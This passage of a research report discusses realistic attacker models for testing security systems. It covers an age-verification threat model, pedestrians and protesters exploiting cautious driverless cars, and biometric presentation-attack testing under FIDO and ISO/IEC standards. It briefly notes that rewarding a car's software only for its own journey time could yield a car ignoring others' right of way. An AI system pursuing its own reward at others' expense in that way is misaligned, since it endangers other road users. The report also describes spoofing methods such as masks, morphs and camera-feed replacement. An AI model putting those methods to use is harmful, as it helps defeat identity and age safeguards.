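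Research rarely measures the money and effort that attackers need. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, of which only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only when it is worthwhile, so the worst case is an exception. Earlier studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services. Tests also tend to leave out human checks. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) found that only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples dealt meaningfully with human factors, and argues that ignoring people who can overrule the AI overstates the damage.

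The evidence from incidents is weaker than it first appears. A database contains only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing pages came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so they would not include a page that fooled it completely. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their answer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their finding for systems that detect network intrusions, but it adds no new count of incidents. Software that writes and tests attack code has also become much better since 2022, so expertise that was scarce then may be easy to obtain now.

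An attacker who doesn't compute gradients may still adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) grants that real attackers may avoid gradients, but assumes that they could make random changes, keep whichever worked best and repeat. The phishing contest supports this, since its winners used their own judgement and a few hundred responses from the detector. The evidence that attackers use simple tricks is therefore a good reason not to insist on gradients or invisible changes, but a poor reason to go back to a static attack set.

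The right assumption about attackers depends on the decision the test will inform. Testers should assume the strongest adaptive attacker when a single success could do grave harm, when the developer can't repair the system after release, or when somebody claims that a defence works in general. Adaptive tests of language models have shown that such claims can fail badly.

A buyer who is choosing a threshold or dividing a budget needs a realistic mix of people instead, because a defence burdens honest users every day. Gilmer's co-author Goodfellow thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. Tekampe and colleagues show that the proportion of attackers can change which system is best. Of four face recognition systems, one made the fewest errors overall only while fakes were very rare, and another did better once they were more common. Fakes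 may be very rare at guarded airport gates and more common on unattended phones.

A partial defence can be worth having against realistic attackers. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to cope with deliberate misspellings, which were common at the time. The filter could not stop every possible trick, so it would fail a worst-case test, but a mail provider that rejected it for that reason would have let in more spam.

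### A threat model for an age check

Suppose a social platform admits people aged 16 and over. New users record a short video of their face, and software estimates their age from it. Anyone the software refuses can show an identity document instead. The platform expects two main opponents. All the entries are planning assumptions that the platform should correct using the results of its first test, and the scores use the Common Criteria points given above.

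| Entry | Under-age user (evader) | Seller of approved accounts (organised fraudster) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get one account and keep it | Get many accounts approved and sell them to children |
| Knowledge | Tips from friends and online videos | Public documents and notes on earlier attempts |
| Access | Own phone, perhaps a willing older relative | Many phones, and software that replaces the camera's picture |
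| Skill | Layman | Proficient |
| Money | Pocket money | A few thousand euros, recovered through sales |
| Time | One evening | Up to a month |
| Attempts | Ten, then a new account | Several hundred, spread over many accounts |
| Risk if caught | Has to start again | Loses unsold accounts, with a small chance of prosecution |
| Attack potential | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, Basic | 4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 12, Enhanced-Basic |
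| Success | The account is still open after 30 days | A buyer can use the account for 30 days, and the seller can repeat the method |
| Test | 200 people aged 13 to 15, with parental consent, who may share tips and earn a voucher if they get in | Hired specialists with 25 working days, at least ten kinds of false video and two ways of feeding it in |

The specialists' time and the variety of their attacks match the minimum that the ISO/IEC draft sets for its middle level of testing. The report lists separately, for each group, the share of people who got in and the number of attempts they needed.

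Alongside these results, the platform reports how many people aged 16 and over the check wrongly refuses, and how long they then wait for an account. It gives separate figures for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are closest to the limit. The threat model leaves out stolen adult accounts and employees who approve accounts by hand, so the platform needs other tests for those. The head of trust and safety reviews the document every three months, and immediately if the check changes or a working trick starts to spread.

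## Testing driverless cars and public robots with people who exploit them

Most people who take advantage of a driverless car or a delivery robot are exploiters, pranksters or protesters, and hardly any of them need technical skill. They only need to know that the vehicle will stop for anyone in its way, which they can learn by stepping in front of it. Because the vehicle stops, the result is delays for its passengers and the traffic behind it rather than collisions.

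### Why a car that always yields can be exploited

Robotics researchers call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes how a robot with very cautious safety rules may make little or no progress among people, because pedestrians quickly learn that they can push in front of it at any time.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, treats a road crossing as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a driver. Pedestrians wait at the kerb today partly because the driver might be distracted or drunk. If cars reliably stop, that reason disappears and people can cross wherever they like. Millard-Ball thought this could make city neighbourhoods better places to walk, but that driverless cars might be adopted slowly there because they would lose so much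 time stopping for pedestrians. The pedestrians in his argument act strategically but are not hostile, and a city might even welcome their behaviour.

A single encounter shows the mechanism. Suppose a pedestrian and a car are about to reach the same spot at once, and each must choose to go slow or fast. The losses in the table are invented and measured in seconds, including the loss from a collision.

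| | Car goes slow | Car goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes slow | Each loses 1 | Pedestrian loses 2, car loses 0 |
| Pedestrian goes fast | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 2 | Each loses 101 |

If the car always goes slow, the pedestrian loses one second by going slow and nothing by going fast. A pedestrian who realizes this goes fast every time, and the car loses two seconds each time they meet.

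Now let the car go fast with probability q. A pedestrian who goes fast loses 101q seconds on average, and one who goes slow loses 2q + (1 − q), which is 1 + q. The two are equal when

101q = 1 + q, so q = 1/100

If the car goes fast more than 1/100 of the time, the pedestrian does better to wait. The losses are symmetrical, so the same limit applies to the pedestrian. When both go fast 1/100 of the time, neither can gain by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. Each loses 1.01 seconds on average, so the car has cut its loss by almost half. They collide only if both go fast, which happens once in 10,000 meetings.

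That rate would be appalling on a real street, but it assumes a collision counts as a loss of only 101 seconds, and people value their lives at more than that. If the loss is 1,000,001 seconds, each side goes fast once in a million meetings and they collide once in a trillion. So in theory, a tiny risk of collision is enough to deter both sides from going fast. The game also has two equilibria in which one side always gives way to the other, and a developer who programs a car to yield unconditionally has chosen the one that is worst for the car.

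Real encounters involve more than one decision. Sequential Chicken, a model that Fox and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides both paths into boxes. On each turn the pedestrian and the car choose at the same time, and each moves one box (slow) or two (fast). If the car is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes away, their choices lead to one of four new positions. The value of the current position, meaning the loss each side should expect from there on, is the equilibrium value of a small game like the one above:

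v(y, x) = value of the game with entries v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2)

The calculation starts at the crossing point, where the outcome is either a collision or a known delay, and works backwards to give a probability of slowing down for every pair of positions. This probability is low far from the crossing, since there will be other chances to yield, and rises towards one half as the two get closer. Neither side can stop completely in the model, so at the last moment two slow movers collide just as surely as two fast ones, and neither can do much better than choose at random. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. One side will almost certainly yield before they reach the crossing, but the small remaining chance of a collision makes the threat credible.

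Experimenters can also use the model to estimate, from how late people yield, how many seconds those people would give up to avoid a collision.

### Paid drivers at a one-lane bridge

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested drivers rather than pedestrians. In their online game, a participant and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to reach the other side, so waiting cost them money. The researchers counted it as bullying if a participant without the right of way forced the computer-controlled car back off the bridge and finished first, or blocked it until the 26-second limit ran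 out.

Eighteen participants faced a car that always backed off to avoid a collision. Another 37 faced a car that was just as cautious until a driver bullied it. In the next round, it retaliated by taking the bridge first and holding the driver up for about 18 seconds, so the driver earned no more than two cents for that round. If the driver then respected the right of way, the car went back to normal.

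About 15% of the participants never bullied the car. All 16 who bullied the cautious car did so more than once. Of the 31 who bullied the retaliating car, 14 stopped after the first time. The other 17 did it again, but most people in this group gave up after a few punishments. If retaliation made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would be very unlikely (p = 0.0016).

Participants usually needed a few rounds to discover that the car would back off. One driver wrote that after noticing how the car reversed, "I would go no matter what". A test with one round per person would therefore have recorded fairly polite driving and missed most of the problem. The participants also knew they were exploiting the car. Only 32% of those who faced the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of those who faced the retaliating one.

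The result for retaliation is less clear than the p-value suggests, because the retaliating car also honked, both when a driver bullied it and throughout the punishment round. In informal trials without the horn, participants had not understood why the car was behaving as it did. Cooper and colleagues think the survey answers point to the punishment rather than the noise, but they say another experiment is needed to separate the two. The share of bullies on a real bridge could also be much lower than 16 in 18, since a crash in a browser game hurts nobody.

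### Pedestrians in front of a real vehicle

Soni and Fox tested a real self-driving vehicle, a small one that carries one passenger, by having 27 volunteers each cross its path 20 times. Twice a second, the vehicle used Sequential Chicken to choose between full speed and half speed. It treated a collision as equal to a 100-second delay, a value taken from earlier experiments. The volunteers were unpaid, but because the number of crossings was fixed, they could go home sooner if they hurried.

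The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after every crossing to keep the contests close, bringing it nearer if the pedestrian had won and moving it further away if the vehicle had. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were real conflicts in which both would have arrived together. Pedestrians won 57% of these, but the adjustments pushed the contests towards an even split, so that figure is a poor guide to how often people would beat such a vehicle on a street.

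The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from about zero at four metres to almost 100% at the crossing point, much as the model predicts. The best fit put the penalty for a collision at three seconds of lost time, whereas Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds in real traffic. In the small game above, lowering the penalty from 101 seconds to three would raise the share of people who go fast from 1% to 50%, so an error of this size would matter a great deal if someone used the number in a car.

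The safety arrangements explain much of the low figure. The vehicle had to keep going when somebody was in its path, so the researchers hid pedestrians from its ordinary obstacle detection. Instead, a person on board held down a switch and could cut the power by letting go. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. They had also read that the person on board would end any crossing that put them in danger.

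Three crossings ended in an emergency stop. The people involved all said later that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. These crossings belong in the results because the people had found and exploited the part of the system that always yields.

The three seconds may also combine fear of injury with the discomfort of a near miss, because the model applies the same penalty whenever both parties are in the boxes next to the crossing point, even if they don't touch. Below one metre the model fits less well, and almost everybody yielded where it predicts even odds. The study is good evidence that people behave roughly as the model describes at very low speed. But it had no comparison group that faced an always-yielding vehicle, so it doesn't show that people exploit a vehicle less when it follows the model.

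### Visitors who tested a shuttle

*Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving shuttle that ran between two indoor stops at a three-day trade fair. Its route passed a pedestrian crossing with red and green signals on screens. Nobody paid the visitors or told them how to behave. Waiting was a minor inconvenience, because the signal was red for only 64 minutes in almost 20 hours and the screens showed a countdown.

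In 208 crossings, pedestrians walked on red 65 times. According to the researchers, most of these pedestrians were knowingly testing what the shuttle would do. Some of the resulting delays exceeded 40 seconds, on a trip that took a median of 109 seconds.

The 208 crossings are most likely the shuttle's own passages through the junction, since the published data contain 207 shuttle trips. The 65 violations would then amount to roughly one for every three passages, with an unknown number of people nearby each time, so 31% (65 divided by 208) is probably not the share of pedestrians who misbehaved. Trade-fair visitors are also unusually curious about new machines. Some would lose interest if they met the shuttle every morning, but others might start using what they had learned to save time.

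### Designing a test that people can exploit

Repetition matters most, and it takes little effort. People found the weakness at the bridge within twenty rounds. An evaluator should report the rate of exploitation for each round as well as the average, because the average doesn't show whether people are learning to exploit the system. If the rate is still rising in the last round, the test was too short. People also tell each other what they learn, so a second group should hear from the first before it starts.

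The reward for participants should match what a real person would gain from exploiting the system. Someone crossing a road wants to save a few seconds, so paying participants for time saved imitates that motive fairly well. A bonus for making the car freeze would instead test how the car handles people who want to obstruct it, such as protesters, which is a different threat. Both tests are useful if the report keeps their results separate.

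Participants also need freedom to misbehave. The instructions for the small-vehicle test told participants how long each step should be and forbade running. The model also assumed that they would follow a straight path, though at least one person didn't. A real exploiter might turn back, wait in the road or bring a friend. The rules should forbid only dangerous behavior, and observers should record every trick participants try, including unexpected ones.

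Safety limits can bias the result in either direction. People take more liberties with a vehicle that can't hurt them, as the emergency stops showed, but low speeds and strict instructions also leave them fewer ways to exploit it. Virtual reality allows collisions at full speed, but participants know that those are harmless too, and Soni and Fox note that participants in earlier virtual reality studies also placed implausibly little weight on avoiding a collision. No set-up can expose participants to real danger and still be ethical. Evaluators should therefore use the laboratory to find out how people exploit a vehicle and how fast they learn, and observe people on the street to find out how many will do it.

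A company that wants to know whether a new version of its delivery robot is easier to delay than the old one could recruit 40 adults, assign half of them at random to each version, and have everyone cross the robot's path 20 times in a fenced yard. Participants would earn a fixed amount for each crossing, minus a deduction for the time they took. They could do anything except touch the robot or run. If the robot is light enough to be safe at its normal speed, the test would avoid the worst distortion in the experiment with the small vehicle. The company would then report how many seconds the participants gained and how many the robot lost, the crossing on which each person first exploited it, and every intervention by staff.

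### Cones, eggs and children in the way

Field studies avoid the problem of participants knowing they are in a test. Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, used an ordinary car with a fake laser sensor and stickers that read "Driverless Vehicle". The driver hid inside a costume that looked like a car seat. Pedestrians who were interviewed had generally believed the car was driverless. In five studies over four years in three countries, the researchers recorded ten cases of "griefing", a term from online games for harassing other players. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive.

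The ten cases show that people do this without being paid or encouraged. The researchers don't compare them with the total number of encounters, so the cases don't show how often it happens. A human was driving, so the studies measure how people treat a car they believe is driverless, not how well any software handles that treatment. Moore and colleagues offer some design principles against griefing but call them speculative.

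Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues reported in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015) that children in a Japanese shopping mall persistently blocked a robot's way, and that some insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers modelled when abuse was likely and had the robot move away in time, which reduced the abuse in the same kind of setting.

Protesters have a different aim and need far less patience. In July 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, shortly before a state commission voted on expanding the services. The group published videos and encouraged others to join in. A cone does no damage and anyone can repeat the trick, so it soon spread across the city.

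People who exploit driverless cars sometimes target the passenger. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was because it would not drive at people, which protected the men but left her stuck. A human driver might have reversed, or at least shouted at them.

The most recent attacks were in Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, reports that police suspect one man of around 30 attacks, in which he blocked the cars with a Toyota and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. Seven of the attacks happened in October. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, explains that the cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, so a few cones can trap one.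 The man's car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

The robotaxis' cameras recorded the man and his car, but this did not stop him. The district attorney's office doubted that he had committed a crime, because he had caused no damage. Investigators were still looking for a legal way to end the attacks. A threat model based on the assumption that cameras deter people would have been wrong about him.

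The two articles differ on the cost, although both draw on the *Denver Post*. Tangermann gives a total of roughly $2,000, while Stumpf writes that cleaning the cars cost up to $2,000, which could mean per car. For 30 attacks, a total of $2,000 is about $67 each, while up to $2,000 per car could total $60,000. Waymo also lost fares because it took the cars out of service.

### What a crash record counts

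Waymo's driverless cars are still in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar roads, according to the company's running comparison. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark predicts, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, whoever was at fault. The 82% corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which Waymo (2026) describes in a September update as at least 841 people spared an injury, assuming each crash would have hurt at least one person.

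The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar figure. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the cars' rate was 4% higher than human drivers', on a small sample. These figures come from the study *Rise of the machines*. Because robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact, its researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The answer was yes or possibly for 22% of the reports.

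These are strong results on injuries, and they come from streets where people were free to try to exploit the cars. But they measure harm in crashes per mile. Waymo includes a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic, which matches how police records count human crashes. A robotaxi stuck behind a row of cones for half an hour adds no crashes and no miles. The figures would look much the same if every pedestrian in the city had learned to stop the cars by stepping out in front of them.

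Rear-end crashes may show a drawback of caution. In August 2026, a human driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, by the company's account, was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the driver for following too closely. Rear-end crashes are the largest remaining group in the company's data, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. This 48% reduction is much smaller than the 96% reduction at junctions. Caution may be one reason for the difference, although the totals don't show why the cars had braked or how often a pedestrian was involved. Even so, the cars are in fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, so frequent yielding has not cancelled out the safety benefit.

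A sceptic could fairly ask why 30 eggings matter when the same company's cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. If the choice were between the two, it would be far better to accept the eggings. Griefing may also fade as people get used to the cars. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis at all should give the crash record much more weight than the Denver incidents.

The objection is weaker for a company deciding how its cars should behave. The Denver attacks are rare per mile, but one person seems to be responsible for all of them. Their number therefore depends on how persistent he is and whether others copy him, and an average over 271 million miles doesn't predict either.

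The most common kind of exploitation may not appear in any record. A pedestrian who steps out early and saves five seconds causes no damage, and nobody reports it. If this delayed each ride by a hypothetical 20 seconds on average, a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week would lose almost 2,800 hours of driving a week, without any incident for a journalist to report. A robotaxi company could measure the real delay from its own sensor data, by counting how often people enter the road in front of its cars without priority and timing how long each car then waits. The most useful measure would be how these figures change in the months after a service opens, on the same streets and at the same times of day.

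### Cars that push back

The obvious remedy is to make the cars more assertive, and honest users would like some of this. Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi passengers in China and took 22 rides themselves for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. Over-cautious driving was among the main complaints, although some passengers felt safer than with a human driver because the cars were cautious. All the interviewees were in their twenties or just under, so the study doesn't show how older passengers would feel.

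Retaliation worked fairly well at the virtual bridge, but conditions there were unusually favourable because the car met the same driver 20 times in a row and always punished the right person. In a city, the next pedestrian is normally a stranger, so a company would have to recognise individual pedestrians, which few cities would tolerate. A car that blocks a road for 18 seconds also delays its own passenger and everybody behind. The retaliation was also limited by design. According to Cooper and colleagues' calculation, the car could have done best for itself by always taking the bridge first, whoever had the right of way. A developer who rewards software only for its own journey time could therefore produce a car that ignores other drivers' right of way.

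A car that follows Sequential Chicken doesn't need to identify what kind of pedestrian it has met, but it relies on people seeing it and thinking about what it might do. Many pedestrians don't. A small child may run after a ball, a blind person may not know that the car is there, and a commuter may be looking at a phone. In the small game above, the car goes fast in one meeting out of 100. This leads to only one collision in 10,000 meetings with a strategic pedestrian, who is careful as well. If the pedestrian walks on regardless, the rate rises to one in 100, so the threat is a hundred times more dangerous to these people than to the exploiters it was meant for.

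Developers could try a bluff instead, in which the car edges forward but always brakes in time. That keeps inattentive people safe if the brakes and sensors are good enough, but exploiters can call the bluff, much as three volunteers did with the operator of the small vehicle. A test can measure how long the bluff lasts by counting the crossings people need before they stop believing it. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close might deter people enough that the car never has to risk a collision. This is plausible, given the small penalty that fitted their data, but it would also make people uncomfortable when they had done nothing wrong, and a frail person might stumble.

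Some responses put nobody at greater risk. A horn or a spoken message can tell people they are in the way, remote staff can speak to somebody blocking a car, and a service can avoid streets where this happens often. These measures may not achieve much on their own, since the visitors at the trade fair ignored a red light they understood. They are still worth testing first, because a failed attempt only wastes time.

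A company that wants a more assertive car needs two tests. In one, paid participants try to exploit both the new version and the old one, as in the yard described above. In the other, a dummy moves into the road without reacting to the car, at different distances, in poor light and from behind parked vehicles. The dummy represents people whom no ethics committee would allow in the experiment. Before testing, the company should decide how much extra risk of hitting the dummy it would accept to reduce delays. It is reasonable to accept no extra risk for a car at normal speed.

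A more assertive driving policy should be compared with the company's own cautious version, not with human drivers. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where the human benchmark predicts 93. If a more assertive policy doubled that number to 14, the company could still truthfully advertise a reduction of about 85%, even though saving passengers a little time had led to seven more crashes that injured pedestrians.

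## Testing biometric and age checks against impostors and evaders

Biometrics laboratories can follow international standards for testing against both zero-effort impostors and presentation attacks, whereas a robotaxi company that wants to test its cars against exploiters has to design most of the test itself.

### Matching strangers at random

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats both photographs as showing the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of one person that fall short of it.

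NIST (2017), the US standards institute, measured false matches by comparing around ten billion pairs of visa photographs of different people. It called these comparisons "fully zero-effort" because it paired people without regard to sex or age.

Face recognition software is now very good at judging whether two photographs show the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports NIST's results from March 2026. At a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, Iris ID's algorithm failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs, yet it ranked only 112th of more than 350 algorithms.

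Random pairing makes the task easier than catching a real impostor, since many of the pairs match a man with a woman, or a teenager with a pensioner. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) covers 195 billion comparisons and gives separate results for pairs who had more in common. For people from one of the countries, an algorithm of the time confused about 1 random pair in 27,000, but 1 in 1,400 when both people had the same sex, age group and country of birth.

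This matters because an impostor can choose whom to impersonate. Suppose a man has 100 stolen passports, all from men of his own age and country, and can test his face against each photograph at home. If each photograph has a 1 in 1,400 chance of matching him, he has about a 7% chance of finding a match. If the chance for each were 1 in 27,000, his overall chance would be 0.4%. He needs no mask, and a zero-effort test with random pairs would miss the advantage he gains by choosing.

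The false match rate also varies between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of NIST's face recognition specialists, reports that a recent algorithm, at a single fixed threshold, confused 1 pair in 24,000 among men aged 20 to 35 from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 among men of the same age from West Africa. The talk also quotes Apple's claim of about one in a million for Face ID and the company's warning that the probability is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

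Even the owner's settings matter. If a phone accepts any of several enrolled fingers, a stranger has several chances to match. With a false accept rate p for one finger and B fingers enrolled, FIDO Alliance calculates the combined rate as

1 − (1 − p)^B

Five fingers at 1 in 50,000 each therefore give about 1 in 10,000.

The assumption that test subjects will cooperate is unusually easy to find in this field. A superseded edition of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* required a test population "motivated to succeed" in using the device. Under the current edition, staff are to discourage deliberate misuse during the test, but they may not delete the data without outside evidence that misuse took place.

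### Running a presentation attack test

The main standard for testing against such attacks is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). The tester first states who the attacker is and whether the test concerns biometric devices in general, a particular application or a vendor's specific claim, then chooses the attack types. An attack type, or "species" in the standard, is the set of all fakes made in the same way from different people's features.

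No selection of recipes covers every possible fake. ISO/IEC estimates that a tester could easily define tens of thousands of recipes for fake fingerprints from today's materials by varying properties such as thickness, moisture and age. Error rates for one set of fakes don't carry over to the next. In the zero-effort test, by contrast, replacing the volunteers with another representative group should change the result very little.

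In FIDO's certification test, the laboratory enrols 15 volunteers and selects 14 types of attack. Six of these, such as holding up a printed photograph, take a layperson less than a day. The other eight, such as using a paper mask or a video of a moving, blinking face, take someone with more skill up to a week. The laboratory makes one fake for each volunteer and attack type, 210 in total. It then checks that each fake works, for example by trying it on a similar device that has no attack detection, because a bad fake could make an insecure product look secure.

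Staff present every instrument ten times, with some natural variation, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 overall. They record every attempt, including those where the sensor does not respond. Those attempts count in the product's favour when the attacker is trying to get in, because the attacker has failed.

The tester's skill can greatly change the results. ISO/IEC therefore recommends repeated rounds to find fakes that work, and cautions that two laboratories may get different rates for the same product. To make laboratories' results comparable, the FIDO Alliance limits testers' freedom. Four of the eight harder attack types must suit the product's technology, which makes the test more demanding than a fixed list would. But FIDO also requires laboratories to give the vendor their recipes for the fakes well before the test, so the vendor can still prepare for the exact attacks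 it will face. The certificate does not cover attacks that take experts more than a week.

### Four error rates

Two of the standard's rates describe the part of a system that detects attacks, and the other two describe the system as a whole:

- APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks of one type that the detector classifies as genuine.
- BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks.
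- IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of impostor attacks of one type that the whole system accepts.
- RIAPAR, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, is IAPAR plus the false reject rate at the same threshold.

Suppose a tester holds 100 masks of one type up to a door camera. The detector accepts 20 as real faces, so the APCER is 20%. Of those 20, 15 also match the person they imitate, so the IAPAR is 15%. Then 1,000 honest users try the door. The detector flags 30 as attacks, so the BPCER is 3%. Another 20 get past the detector but fail to match their own records, which brings the total rejected to 50 and the false reject rate to 5%. The RIAPAR is the IAPAR plus the false reject rate, or 15% + 5% = 20%.

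RIAPAR shows when a system blocks attacks by rejecting legitimate users too. A camera that rejects everybody has an IAPAR of zero but a RIAPAR of 100%. RIAPAR is less useful for choosing between products, because it gives a percentage point of accepted attacks the same weight as a point of rejected users. The operator of a bank vault would tolerate far more rejected users to stop an attack than the operator of a gym would.

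A vendor can also quote whichever rate makes its product look better. A system whose detector misses many masks can still have a low IAPAR if the masks are poor likenesses. That system would become less secure as soon as somebody made better masks.

### How an average hides the attack that works

ISO/IEC requires separate rates for each attack type, and a small calculation shows why. Take a face check that goes through FIDO's 2,100 attempts with these results:

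| Attack types | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen types, one success each | 1,950 | 13 | 0.7% |
| One kind of mask | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| All types together | 2,100 | 118 | 5.6% |

Attackers who learn which mask works will use it, and for them the rate is 70%. The overall rate of 5.6% is below the 7% limit, but it applies only to attackers who pick a type of attack at random.

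The ISO/IEC standard compares two systems. One detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of attacks of every type. ISO/IEC considers the first system worse in a security analysis, because anyone who discovers the tenth type can get in every time. If something else rules that type out, such as a guard who would notice a full-head mask, the first system is better.

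### FIDO's current limits

The January 2025 rulebook covers components, such as a phone's fingerprint reader, and remote face checks, which compare a selfie with an identity document.

| Certificate | Subjects for false accepts and rejects | False accepts | False rejects | Accepted attacks, each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| Component, Level 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
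| Component, Level 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Component, Level 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |
| Remote face check, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Remote face check, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% with the picture from the document's chip | 7% |

Remote face checks must also keep the rate of successful attacks to 4% or less across all attack types combined. With 150 attempts per type, a 7% limit allows ten successful attacks and a 15% limit allows 22.

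In a fingerprint test, up to four fingers of one volunteer count as separate "subjects". The rulebook's text contradicts its table by applying the 0.01% limit to Levels 2 and 2+ rather than 1+ and 2+. The table appears to be right, because Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* describes a fingerprint reader certified at Level 2 against a false accept limit of 1%.

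That reader accepted no strangers, wrongly rejected 3.6% of genuine attempts and accepted fewer than 1% of 2,100 attacks. An overall rate below 1% could still include 20 successes with a single type of attack, or 13% of the 150 attempts with that type, but the certificate allows no more than ten successes per type. A buyer can therefore learn more from a pass with a limit for each type than from a lower average. Buyers should still ask the vendor for the rate for each type, because the laboratory may not disclose its report to them.

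The limits apply to one transaction, and laboratories switch off any cap on repeated transactions during the test. A remote face check may allow five transactions. If each had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in 30% of the time. Real transactions are not independent, since a mask that failed once will probably fail again, but the buyer's risk is still likely to be higher than the figure on the certificate.

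### What public tests found

NIST published a comparison of attack detection software in 2023. It covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers, all using ordinary pictures or video without special sensors. The nine attack types ranged from a photograph held up to the camera to elaborate masks, and NIST tested both impersonation and evasion. Some algorithms detected two or three types well, but none detected them all. When NIST combined the scores of four of the best algorithms on impersonation, the combination did better than any one of them.

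These results are three years old and are weak evidence of which product is best today. The finding that detection varies greatly by attack type is more likely to remain true than any ranking. The results also don't apply to phones that measure depth or infrared light. ISO/IEC explains that stored pictures are often inadequate for testing attack detection, because a device may rely on signals that nobody recorded.

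The US Department of Homeland Security divided its tests of remote identity checks into three tracks, which tested whether software could recognise a false identity document, match a selfie to the picture on a document, and detect a presentation attack, such as a mask. Testing these separately shows which component is weak, but not how often an attacker would get through the whole process. Multiplying the error rates to estimate that would be a mistake. If 10% of false documents and 10% of masks got through, the combined rate would be 1% only if the two results were independent, and they may not be, because an attacker who practises can bring the best document and the best mask.

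Face morphing does not fit neatly into any one of these tracks. Somebody blends two people's photographs into a single picture that resembles both and uses it to apply for a passport. The passport is genuine, and the person at the gate shows their own face. Grother points out that software which examines only the suspect picture can work well on morphs from a program represented in its training data, but does not generalise to new methods. Comparing the picture with a live photograph at the border is more reliable, because the software can also use information about the person's identity.

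### People who want no match

In Grother's terms, an impostor tries to maximise the similarity score, while an evader, whom the standard calls a concealer, tries to minimise it. The evader's task is usually easier. Both have to get past the attack detector and the quality check, but an impostor also has to match a particular person.

Tests against impostors and evaders need different measures of success. For evaders at a camera that searches a list of wanted people, ISO/IEC measures the share of attempts in which the search does not return the person's own record. An attacker may also want to be rejected by an ordinary lock. For example, someone being forced to unlock a phone may cover part of their face to keep it locked.

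Evaders may not need any equipment. Face recognition works within what Grother calls a capture envelope, a range of acceptable conditions such as angle, lighting and sharpness. Somebody who keeps looking at the floor may stay outside it. A laboratory that discards poor pictures before calculating its error rate would then discard the successful evasions. Discarding attempts that produce no usable picture causes the same problem. FIDO is right to count these as failed attacks by an impostor, but at a watch-list camera they may be successful evasions.

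### Video that never passes through the camera

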